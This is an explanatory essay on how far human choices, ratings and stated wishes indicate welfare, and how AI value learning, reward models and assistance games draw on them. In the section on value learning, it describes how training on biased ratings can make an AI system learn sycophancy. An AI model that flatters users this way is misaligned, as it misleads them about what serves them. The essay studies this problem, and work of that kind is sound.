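# Which Human Preferences Should an AI Treat as Evidence of Human Welfare?

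## What it means to treat a preference as evidence of welfare

Moral philosophy and welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges policies by their effects on people's lives, both study how far a person's preferences show what is good for that person. Developers of AI systems now face the same question in practice. To benefit its users, a system needs information about what is good for them, and nearly all of it comes from what they do and say: what they choose, how they rate the system's answers, what they ask for, and how they report feeling afterwards. These signals often conflict, even when they come from the same person.

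Suppose a man has instructed his AI assistant to stop him from sending messages while he is angry. Late one night, angry with his sister, he asks it for help with an email to her about who will look after their mother. The assistant writes a conciliatory draft and a harsh one. He gives the conciliatory draft a thumbs-up but sends the harsh one. A month later, when he and his sister are no longer speaking, he says that he should have phoned her. His instruction, rating, choice and regret each indicate a preference for a different action.

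### Welfare, preferences and signals

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not the person acts on it or states it. Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what someone chooses, and "stated" when the person reports it in answer to a question. A rating is a judgment on an AI's output, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two responses. Some signals involve no ranking, such as a wince or a remark about having slept badly for a week.

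Most philosophical theories of welfare fall into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes better when the world is as she prefers it to be, whatever she feels about it. Objective list theorists hold that certain goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, improve a life whether or not the person wants them. All three have known difficulties. Against hedonism, Pach (2020), in the bachelor's thesis *The Evidential Solution?*, imagines two men who both feel happy because they believe they are healthy, but one has an illness he does not know about. The healthy man seems better off, although their feelings are the same. Against desire theories, Pach adapts an example from Derek Parfit in which a student in Groningen, after a conversation on a train, comes to prefer that Rotterdam build a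 bridge rather than a tunnel, and never learns that the city built the bridge. The bridge satisfies his preference but changes nothing in his life. Nobody has produced an objective list that looks both complete and valid for everyone.

### Two claims about preference and welfare

One view of why preferences matter to welfare is that being better off consists in having one's preferences satisfied. If this constitutive claim is true, sending the harsh email benefited the man to the extent that he preferred sending it, and only another of his preferences could count against it. The weaker, evidential claim is that preferences indicate welfare under certain conditions, whatever welfare turns out to be. A developer who accepts only the evidential claim can discount a preference, check it against other signals, or set it aside when there is good reason to think the person misjudged.

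Two facts count against the constitutive claim, at least for the preferences people actually have. As Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, people's preferences are not always self-interested, and false beliefs can lead even a self-interested person to prefer what is worse for her. Pach retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn that raises another problem, about sequences of choices. A man wears a machine with 1,000 settings, each almost unnoticeably more painful than the one before. Every week he can move up one setting and receive €10,000. Each step looks worth the money, so he takes it, until he is in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to be back at zero. An AI that learned from each weekly choice in isolation would conclude that the top setting is best for him.

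A common revision of the preference-satisfaction theory counts only the preferences a person would have if she were well informed and reasoned without error. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying even an informed, rational preference does not constitute well-being, because ranking one thing above another does not make it good for the person who ranks it. Philosophers still disagree about this, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* replies to five of the most influential objections to such theories. Whichever side is right, developers still face much of the evidential problem. Even if welfare did consist in satisfied informed preferences, a click or a thumbs-up from a tired, half-informed user would only be evidence of what those preferences are.

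### Mill on desire as evidence

The idea that desire is evidence of the good is older than modern welfare economics. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the only proof that an object is visible is that people actually see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Likewise, he wrote, "the sole evidence it is possible to produce" that anything is desirable as an end is that people desire it.

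Critics, most famously G. E. Moore in *Principia Ethica* (1903), objected that the comparison depends on a double meaning. "Visible" means able to be seen, while "desirable" means worth desiring, and people plainly desire things that are not worth it. The objection is strong if Mill meant that being desired proves a thing good. It is much weaker if he meant that desire is only evidence, as his word "evidence" suggests, since there can be evidence for a false conclusion. Mill was a hedonist who thought that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so on his theory people's desires indicate their good but do not constitute it. He also did not treat all preferences as equal evidence. To find out which of two pleasures is better, he proposed asking people who have experienced both.

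The word "sole" is harder to defend. A chemist who finds arsenic in a glass has evidence that the drink is bad for the thirsty woman reaching for it, whatever she wants at that moment. Mill could answer that we regard arsenic as harmful only because people want to live and avoid pain, so the chemist's evidence still depends on desires. But those desires, which many people have held over a long time, are different from the woman's desire for the drink, and they outweigh it. If some desires can correct others, someone has to explain which ones to trust.

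### The evidential view and its conditions

Hausman and McPherson offer such an explanation. They wanted to defend cost-benefit analysis, in which economists compare policies by adding up what people would be willing to pay for the results. Economists had usually justified the method by saying that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. Hausman and McPherson reject that view and argue that the method does not need it. They maintain that when a person is concerned with her own interests and is a reasonably good judge of what will serve them, her preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for her, whichever philosophical theory of welfare is correct.

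Hausman later divided the condition about judgment in two, requiring that the person have true beliefs about her options and that she be competent at evaluating what is good for her. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, illustrates the conditions with a drink that contains arsenic. A woman who knows what is in the glass, knows that dying would be bad for her, and is looking after her own interests will not drink it. Another woman might drink it because she has never heard of arsenic, or in despair, wrongly believing that death would be good for her. She might also drink it with a clear head, because her death is the only way to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions of people contains the same poison. An observer who saw only the choice could not tell these cases apart, and the choice does not show in any of them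 that the drink was good for her.

Pach reports two reasons from Hausman and McPherson's paper for trusting a person's preferences when the conditions hold. First, she usually knows more about her own circumstances than an official does, and has more reason to care. Second, her mistakes are less likely to form a pattern. If a thousand people each misjudge a policy in their own way, many of the errors cancel out, whereas an official who misjudges it on behalf of all of them repeats one error a thousand times. This second reason applies poorly to an AI assistant that talks to millions of people in a similar manner, because a manner that misleads one user may well mislead the others in the same direction.

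The condition about self-interest is hard to check from behaviour because the word "prefer" has two ordinary senses. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo discusses Hausman's example of Jill, who drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. She prefers wine in one sense, but all things considered she prefers water. Fanciullo calls her liking for the wine a genuine preference, because it rests on what attracts her, and her readiness to drink the water a behavioural preference, because it includes everything that moves her to act, including duties. He argues that choice is closely connected only with behavioural preference, and welfare only with genuine preference. If he is right, even a perfect record of Jill's choices would leave out the preferences that bear most directly on her welfare.

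The man with the email fits the conditions poorly. His anger and the late hour cast doubt on his judgment, and he may have sent the harsh draft for his mother's sake and not his own. Hausman (2012) concludes in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of welfare. Other philosophers would object that respect for a person's autonomy is a reason in its own right. Hersch grants that autonomy may favour relying on preferences, but adds that this does not make them a better measure of welfare.

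### Whether the evidence is reliable, or the best available

Evidence can be too weak to act on. In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) accepts that preferences may be fallible evidence of welfare, but he also wants an argument that self-interested preferences are either reliable enough or the best evidence available. He thinks Hausman and McPherson have supplied neither argument.

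Part of the trouble, on Pach's account of Sarch's argument, is that "self-interested" is ambiguous. It could describe preferences about oneself, but people's reasons are usually mixed. For example, someone may favour one site for a bridge both because it shortens her commute and because it is convenient for her elderly father. It could also describe preferences for what is actually good for oneself, but then an economist would have to know what is good for a person before using her preferences to find out. Sarch settles on a reading closer to what Hausman and McPherson seem to have meant, in which a person's preference for A over B is self-interested if she prefers A because she judges that her life would go better with it.

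On that reading, a preference is only as good as evidence as the judgment behind it. Someone who has been manipulated into wanting something will often have been manipulated into judging that it would be good for her. Better information does not always help. If an objective list theory is true and most people judge their lives by how they feel, their judgments could be well informed and still miss what matters. The reliability of preferences therefore depends partly on which theory of welfare is true, a question Hausman and McPherson had hoped to avoid.

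Sarch also doubts that preferences are the best evidence of welfare. An in-depth interview or a psychological assessment would probably reveal more about how someone's life is going than her willingness to pay for a bridge. Governments rarely have time for either, and he allows that preferences might offer the best balance between reliability and practicality, though someone would have to compare them with the alternatives to establish this. Practicality is a weaker reason for an AI assistant to rely on preferences, because it can easily ask a user what she is trying to achieve or how last week's advice turned out.

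### Whether anyone can apply the conditions without a theory

The evidential view also requires someone to tell when its conditions hold. To decide whether a person is a good judge of her own welfare, one needs some idea of what her welfare is, but Hausman and McPherson had promised to do without a theory of welfare. Hausman replies that common knowledge is enough, since everyone accepts platitudes such as "enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it" (quoted in Hersch) and nobody needs a philosophical theory to know them.

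Platitudes about welfare can help us judge evidence without choosing between hedonism and its rivals. In one experiment that Hersch cites, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being much happier with their lives as a whole. Everybody knows that a dime hardly changes how well a life is going, so those reports were poor evidence of welfare. One worry is that platitudes cover only easy cases, in which nobody needs to consult preferences anyway. Hersch suggests that they can still show in which kinds of situation people judge well, so that a policy-maker can trust choices in similar situations where no platitude applies.

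His own objection is that the same reasoning supports other measures equally well. It is also a platitude that people can usually tell how satisfied they are with their lives, so surveys of life satisfaction count as evidence too. This is a problem only when choices and surveys disagree, as they sometimes do. The economist Richard Easterlin found that income and happiness go together within a country but much less clearly between countries or over time. Other economists dispute this finding, but if it is right, a government that relies on income will rank some policies differently from one that relies on reported satisfaction, and the evidential view gives no reason to prefer either measure.

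Hersch takes this further in a later paper, *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*. He argues that an account meant to guide policy should concern welfare as a whole, give useful guidance, and avoid relying on any theory of welfare, but he finds no account that meets all three requirements. He would give up the last one. As a compromise, he treats welfare in policy as experiences that are in touch with reality and that the person endorses. Hausman keeps to a more modest position. In *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* (2022), he again defends a cautious use of preferences as indicators of well-being.

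Both of them seem right about some cases. We can see without a theory that a lasting break with his sister is bad for the man in the example, other things being equal, and such platitudes settle many of the decisions an assistant faces. They help little when a user has to choose between an hour of pleasant conversation, which she would enjoy more, and an hour of tedious piano practice, which would leave her more satisfied later. In such a case, a developer who claims to have no theory of welfare still relies on one by choosing which signal to measure.

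### The evidential idea in numbers

Probability theory gives the evidential view an exact form. Let A and B be two responses, and suppose that an AI starts with even odds that A is the better one for the user. Bayes' rule states how a choice of A should change those odds:

odds after the choice = odds before × (chance of choosing A if A is better ÷ chance of choosing A if B is better)

If users pick the better option 80% of the time, the fraction is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. The odds that A is better rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

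Now suppose A is the flattering response, and users pick the flattering response 75% of the time whether or not it is better for them. The fraction is 0.75 ÷ 0.75, or 1, and the probability stays at 0.5. The user's preference is sincere but carries no information about her welfare. Real cases will often lie in between. If users pick A 90% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse, a choice of A raises the probability that A is better to 0.6. A preference can even be evidence that the chosen option is worse. Among people with a compulsion who pick the better option only 30% of the time, a choice of A lowers the probability that A is better to 0.3.

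More data does not correct a wrong assumption about why people choose what they do. Suppose 100 users independently choose between responses A and B, one of which is better for all of them, and 75 pick A because it flatters them. A developer who believes that users pick the better response 80% of the time will multiply the odds that A is better by 4 for each of the 75 choices and divide them by 4 for each of the other 25. Starting from even odds, the developer will arrive at about 10³⁰ to 1, although the correct odds are still 1 to 1.

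The same arithmetic illustrates Hersch's objection. If a user's choice favours A, her later report favours B, and each signal is right 80% of the time with independent errors, the probability that A is better returns to 0.5. If the later report is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.31. The answer depends on the two percentages, which one can measure only by comparing the signals with something already known about what is good for people. Without that knowledge, one must assume which behaviour expresses a person's good and which is error. Researchers call this a normative assumption, and it cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

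### How an AI learns from these signals

Value learning is any method by which an AI infers what people want or value from signals they give. In one common method, people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives higher scores to responses people would probably prefer. They then train the AI to produce responses that score well. The only information about welfare in this process is whatever the comparisons carry. If the people comparing responses tended to favour flattery, the reward model will give flattery high scores and the AI will learn to flatter, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy.

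People disagree about which signals such a system should learn from. One view is that choices and ratings are the best evidence, because people know their own lives and anyone who overrules them may know less. Another is that only informed preferences count, meaning what the man would have preferred that night with better information, clearer reasoning or more time to reflect. Hedonists and others who put experience first would look at how things feel, including his misery in the month after the email and his aversion to more of it. A fourth view is that the AI should follow values and the norms of its role, as a good doctor or adviser does, rather than try to satisfy preferences as such. The last view gives most weight to shared reactions, meaning the likings, aversions and judgments that most people have across groups that otherwise differ, such as a dislike of being at odds with one's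 own family.

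## The view that choices and ratings are the best evidence

The idea of learning what is good for people from their choices comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by their purchases, without any claims about their minds. If a shopper buys tea when she could have bought coffee for the same money, she reveals a preference for tea, and she is consistent as long as she never buys coffee when she could have had tea. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if she were maximising the expected value of a single number, which economists call utility. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find this model of human choice in recommender systems and in the main methods for training AI on human feedback.

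### The case for deferring to choices

Hausman and McPherson point out that a person usually knows her own circumstances better than an official does. This applies even more to an AI assistant, which may see only one conversation. A user may turn down a better-paid job because of a colleague she cannot stand or a child who has just settled at school, and her choice reflects such reasons even if she never mentions them to the assistant.

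Choices also require people to give something up. Someone who says in a survey that she would pay more for free-range eggs loses nothing if this is untrue, but at the shop she has to hand over the money. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that economists usually trust choices over statements, because statements may fail to predict behaviour and may reflect what people think the questioner wants to hear. This is a much stronger argument for trusting purchases than for trusting ratings, since a thumbs-up is free.

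Behaviour is also plentiful. Few users fill in surveys, but all of them click, rephrase, give up and come back. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that people reveal information about their preferences unintentionally. A household robot that finds shoes lined up by the front door can infer that somebody arranged them and wanted them that way.

The moral argument is against paternalism. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill wrote that the strongest reason not to interfere with people's purely personal conduct is that the interference will probably be mistaken. An assistant that overrules its users for their own good replaces their judgment with its developer's. Someone who defends relying on choices for this reason can admit that people often choose badly, and need only show that those who correct them would usually do worse.

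### Russell's proposal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has developed the best-known version of this view for AI. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell opposes giving a recommendation system the fixed goal of getting clicks, arguing that it will learn to manipulate people so that their clicking becomes more predictable.

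He and his colleagues express the proposal as an "assistance game". A human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what produces it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences, revises the probabilities as it watches the human act, and then acts itself. The human may also act in a way that teaches the robot. What the robot should conclude from an action therefore depends on the human's whole strategy, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit. For example, the robot should interpret an action differently if the human is demonstrating a task rather than simply doing it.

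Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that a user would like a certain trip, which would then be worth 10 to her, and a 30% chance that she would hate it, which would make it worth −20. If the assistant books the trip at once, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. If it asks first and she knows whether she would like the trip, she will accept only if she would, so the expected benefit is 0.7 × 10, or 7.

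The advantage of asking shrinks if the user makes mistakes. When she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, asking is worth 4.4, and when she is wrong more than about 46% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking. Asking also helps less when the assistant is already confident. If it is 99% sure she would like the trip, it expects 9.7 from booking but only about 7.9 from asking, given the same 20% error rate. The deference in Russell's design depends on the machine staying uncertain and on people being fairly good judges.

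Russell knows that people do not always judge well. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his remark that when two people play chess, one usually loses, "but not on purpose". A robot that assumed every move showed what the player wanted would conclude that the loser was trying to lose. Russell accepts that robots will need much better models of human thinking to learn from irrational behaviour, and he lists changing preferences among the open problems.

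*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper objection. An assistance game assumes that a person has a utility function and allows for doubt only about which one. The man who sent the harsh email to his sister may have had no settled ranking of the two drafts for a machine to discover.

### From choices to utilities

To learn from behaviour, a machine needs a model of how likely a person is to choose each option, given what she wants. AI researchers mostly use the Boltzmann model, which takes its name from a formula in physics:

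P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that the person picks option c, and E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from it. ∝ means "proportional to", so each option's probability is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all the options. β measures how closely her choices follow her utilities.

Suppose phoning his sister is worth 2 to the man in the example, sending the conciliatory email 1, and sending the harsh email 0. If β is 0, he chooses at random, with a one-third chance of each option. If β is 1, he phones 67% of the time, sends the conciliatory email 24% of the time, and sends the harsh one 9% of the time. If β is 3, he phones 95% of the time and sends the harsh email about one time in 400.

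The machine runs this calculation in reverse. Given that he sent the harsh email, it compares the utilities above with the opposite ones, in which the harsh email is worth 2 and phoning is worth 0. His choice multiplies the odds in favour of the opposite utilities by about 7 if β is 1 and by about 400 if β is 3, and leaves them unchanged if β is 0. A developer who sets β high is therefore trusting the man's judgment that night. Doubling all the utilities and halving β leaves every probability the same, so choices alone cannot show what β should be, or whether a person is careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones.

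Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann model as the one that adds the fewest assumptions when all we know about a person is that, on average, she gets within a certain distance of the best available result. The model allows for mistakes, but the only pattern it allows in them is that larger mistakes are rarer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors follow other patterns. For instance, people give losses more weight than equal gains and misjudge very high and very low probabilities.

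### Ratings and the Bradley-Terry model

With only two options, the Boltzmann model turns into an older one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Each response gets a score r, and the scores determine how often people will prefer one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, A's score must be about 1.39 higher than B's. If they prefer B to C 60% of the time, B's score must be about 0.41 higher than C's. The odds multiply (4 × 1.5 = 6), so the model predicts that raters will prefer A to C about 86% of the time, although nobody has compared them. If most raters preferred C to A, no set of scores could fit all three results.

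A reward model learns such scores from text. Suppose it first gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.5, which amounts to a 38% chance that a rater will prefer A. If the rater does prefer A, the training program changes the model slightly to raise A's score relative to B's. The lower the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, the larger the change. Once trained, the model can score responses that no person has seen.

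Only the difference between the scores matters in this formula, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction. When a user picks the less misleading of two bad answers, the reward model is trained to score that answer higher than the other, just as it is when a user picks the better of two good answers. Such comparisons cannot show whether either answer helped the user.

Christiano and colleagues used this method to train deep neural networks in 2017, and in 2022 OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers first train a system on large amounts of text and on examples of good answers. They then train it to score well, usually limiting how far it can move from that starting point. Many use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the system using people's comparisons without a separate reward model, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it rests on the same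 assumption about human preferences. Developers also use AI graders that apply written principles, and automatic checks of whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs. Human comparisons are now one of several training signals, and developers commonly pool these comparisons as if one person had made them all.

### Every signal as a choice

Jeon and colleagues extended the Boltzmann model to nearly everything a person does around a machine. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options. Learning from a signal requires specifying which options the person was choosing from and what each option means for the machine's own behaviour, which they call the option's grounding.

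The off switch is the clearest example of how an action can be treated as a choice. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running. If switched off, the robot stands still after what it has done so far, and if left running, it does whatever it was about to do. The robot can infer that the person preferred the first outcome, and can avoid the same mistake next time without anyone having to stop it. Spoken instructions, a push on a robot's arm and a demonstration of a task can all be treated as choices in the same way.

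Some signals carry more information than others. In one example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug, and a person compares two routes that both end at the goal. Her answer can show that she wants the robot to keep off the rug, but not whether she cares about the goal. If she demonstrates a route herself, she rules out far more possibilities about what she wants, since she could have gone anywhere.

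The method can also easily go wrong because the machine usually has to guess the set of options. The man who sent the harsh email may have been choosing between two drafts, or between two drafts and a phone call. If an assistant includes the phone call, it will count his choice as evidence that he would rather send a harsh email than phone, although he may never have thought of phoning.

### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from errors

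A woman who has sworn off cake eats a slice. Most people would say that she likes cake, wants to eat less of it, and gave in. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that her behaviour alone cannot establish this. The paper models a person as a reward function and a "planner". The reward function gives the value to her of every action in every situation, and the planner, which includes all her good sense and all her mistakes, turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

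Three readings fit the cake equally well:

| Reading | Value of eating the cake | Value of leaving it | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational lover of cake | 1 | 0 | She takes the better option |
| Anti-rational hater of cake | −1 | 0 | She takes the worse option |
| Person with no preference | 0 | 0 | She eats the cake whatever the values are |

The readings predict the same behaviour, but the help an assistant should give depends on which one is right. It should offer the woman more cake if she loves it and keep cake away from her if she hates it, and it has no reason to do either if she has no preference. Watching her for longer doesn't show which reading is right, because her vow at breakfast and her regret the next morning are also behaviour, and every reading can explain them. If she loves cake, she may also like making vows and voicing regrets, while if she hates it, she may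 dislike doing these things and do them anyway. The problem remains even when, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer knows exactly what she would do in every possible situation. They add that, whatever a machine then does for her, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the machine's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any full explanation of the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The three strange readings are only slightly longer than that program. The reading of her as a lover of cake adds the rule "whatever she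 does is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0".

The sensible reading needs a much longer description, which has to include how much weaker her resolve is at night than in the morning, and whether chocolate cake weakens it more than fruit cake. Real biases have this kind of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity therefore favours the strange readings. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish the sensible reading from one in which the woman wants the opposite of everything we think she wants and reliably fails to get it. Reversing both her values and her way of deciding adds only a few symbols to the description.

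The proof that the strange readings are short holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible reading is longer. They support this with evidence that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even one person's judgments about it change from one occasion to another. The mirror image would remain a problem even if the conjecture were false.

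People nevertheless judge what others want and when they make mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that a machine would need some of these assumptions too. Choices could still be the best evidence of what someone wants, but the result shows that a machine needs more than choices.

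### What the replies assume

The Boltzmann model already makes the normative assumption that errors are random. If the woman eats cake on nine evenings out of ten, a machine with β set to 1 will infer that eating it gives her about 2.2 more units of utility than leaving it.

One reply is to build known biases into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for hyperbolic discounting, in which a day's delay matters far more if it starts today than if it starts next week. Suppose the cake gives a pleasure of 6 at once and a harm of 10 the next day, and the woman divides each value by one plus the number of days she has to wait for it. A week ahead, the pleasure counts for 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, and the harm for 10 ÷ 9, or 1.11, so she decides not to eat the cake. When the cake is in front of her, the pleasure counts for 6 and the harm for only 10 ÷ 2, or 5, so she eats it.

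A machine with this model can explain both the vow and the lapse with one stable set of values, in which the cake does her more harm than good. It reaches that answer only because a developer decided that her undiscounted values express her good and that her impatience is an error. Another developer could count the impatience as part of what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that psychologists have surely not found every bias, and that a machine will mistake any bias missing from its model for a preference.

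Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that machines could learn people's biases from data along with their preferences. A machine might start by assuming that people are nearly rational, then adjust that assumption to fit what they do. It might also learn what mistakes people make on tasks where the developer already knows their goal, such as getting out of a maze. The first method excludes by assumption someone who hates cake but chooses it because they consistently act against their own preferences. The second assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes about cake as they do in mazes, and that the developer was right about what they wanted in the maze.

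*Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, proposes a rule that stays closer to choices. Under this rule, one option counts as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when both are available. If she chooses differently in the morning and at night, the rule gives no ranking. To rank more options, an economist may set aside some choices if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and are hit by a car coming from the right. Stepping out is not evidence that they wanted to be hit, because they were not attending to the relevant facts.

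This rule guards well against paternalism, since an observer has to show a failure of attention, memory or understanding before overruling anyone. But it leaves many cases open. The woman with the cake knows what she is eating, and hunger is not a misunderstanding, so the rule may not favor either her vow or her lapse. Applying it also requires normative assumptions about what counts as a misunderstanding and which circumstances should make no difference to her good. An economist who thinks hunger makes cake a better option will treat cake at night and cake in the morning as different goods, and so find no conflict between her vow and her lapse.

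### Why long sessions can mean value or compulsion

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what happens when a platform tries to benefit its users but measures benefit by how long they stay. They compare the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the crisps or hoped that someone would take the bowl away.

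Their model gives each user two decision-makers. An impulsive system 1 reacts to the item on the screen, and a far-sighted system 2 cares about the value of the whole visit. After every item there is a probability p that system 1 is hooked, in which case the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item it still wants more with probability q, and once it has had enough, further items give it nothing. Each item is worth v on average while system 2 is interested, and the time it takes would have been worth 1 elsewhere. These assumptions lead to two formulas:

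expected number of items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − 1) ÷ (1 − q) − p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wants, and the second covers the part in which she would like to leave but keeps scrolling. More of either makes the visit longer, but more wanted items make it better and more compulsive scrolling makes it worse.

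Two feeds can therefore look identical to the platform. Suppose v is 2.1 in both. In the first, q is 0.9 and p is 0, so the user views 10 items on average and gains 11. In the second, q is 0.8 and p is five sixths. She also views 10 items on average, but half of them come after she has lost interest, so she gains only 0.5.

The model also explains why heavy users sometimes quit without warning. Keep v at 2.1 and q at 0.8, and let the platform gradually choose content that is harder to put down:

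| Chance that an item hooks system 1 (p) | Expected items viewed | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 0.84 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions grow longer with each change until a visit would leave the user worse off on average, and then system 2 stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the content with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. If content that hooks people is also more valuable to them, session length and benefit rise together at first, but then benefit falls as sessions keep getting longer.

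This theoretical model does not show how many real platforms resemble the crisps. It also makes a normative assumption, since Kleinberg and colleagues take the preferences of system 2 to be the user's actual ones. The model still gives some support to those who defend choices as evidence. In it, system 2 decides whether a user returns to the app, so if she keeps coming back, her visits do her more good than harm on average, though the length of a visit is much weaker evidence of its benefit.

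### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether people's choices on a real platform differ from their considered wishes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter, now X, at least a few times a week. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by the predicted chance that a user would reply, repost, linger or react in some other way. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that this algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read the tweets from both lists in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

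The recent tweets were the baseline because they reflect participants' own decisions about whom to follow. The effects below are differences from that baseline in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers vary.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
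| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with this algorithm than with a simple list of recent tweets, so by that measure they preferred it. When asked, they preferred its selection only very slightly overall, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones in the baseline. What people said they wanted therefore conflicted with their engagement only for political tweets, and the gap was modest.

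Stated wishes can also be poor evidence of welfare. Milli and colleagues also selected the ten tweets that each person most wanted from the roughly 20 that the person had seen. This selection contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's. Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and attacks on that side remained about as common as in Twitter's selection. People asked for less hostility towards their own group, which may please them without making them better informed. However, the pool of tweets was small, and the algorithm had chosen about half of it. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. They answered questions about a single moment, so the study cannot show how either ranking would affect people over months.

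A later study suggests that some choices are much better evidence than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and independence, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts they saw. People's own values correlated at 0.30 (on a scale from −1 to 1) with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was large for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans, whose correlation was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

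The difference seems to depend on what people were doing when they chose. Posts that participants liked or reposted tended to match their values, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies barely matched Republicans' values and slightly contradicted Democrats' values, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but X is known to give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm with such weights would show people more posts that make them argue, and then learn from those arguments. Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation experimentally, and their figures on individual reactions come from only 961 actions by 149 people.

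## The view that only informed preferences count

Defenders of informed preferences think an AI should give people what they would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and had thought clearly about them. A thirsty woman who reaches for a glass of arsenic, thinking it is water, does not want arsenic and would leave the glass alone if she knew what was in it. Defenders of the view think many ordinary choices contain smaller mistakes of the same kind.

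In *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, Roberto Fumagalli distinguishes three kinds of preference. Actual preferences are those a person happens to have when she chooses. Informed preferences are those she can form with accurate information and careful judgment. Ideal preferences are those she would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. Informed and ideal preferences must both meet conditions on information and consistency. Consistency requires, for example, that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice. Fumagalli treats these conditions as a matter of degree for informed preferences, allowing some ignorance and inconsistency.

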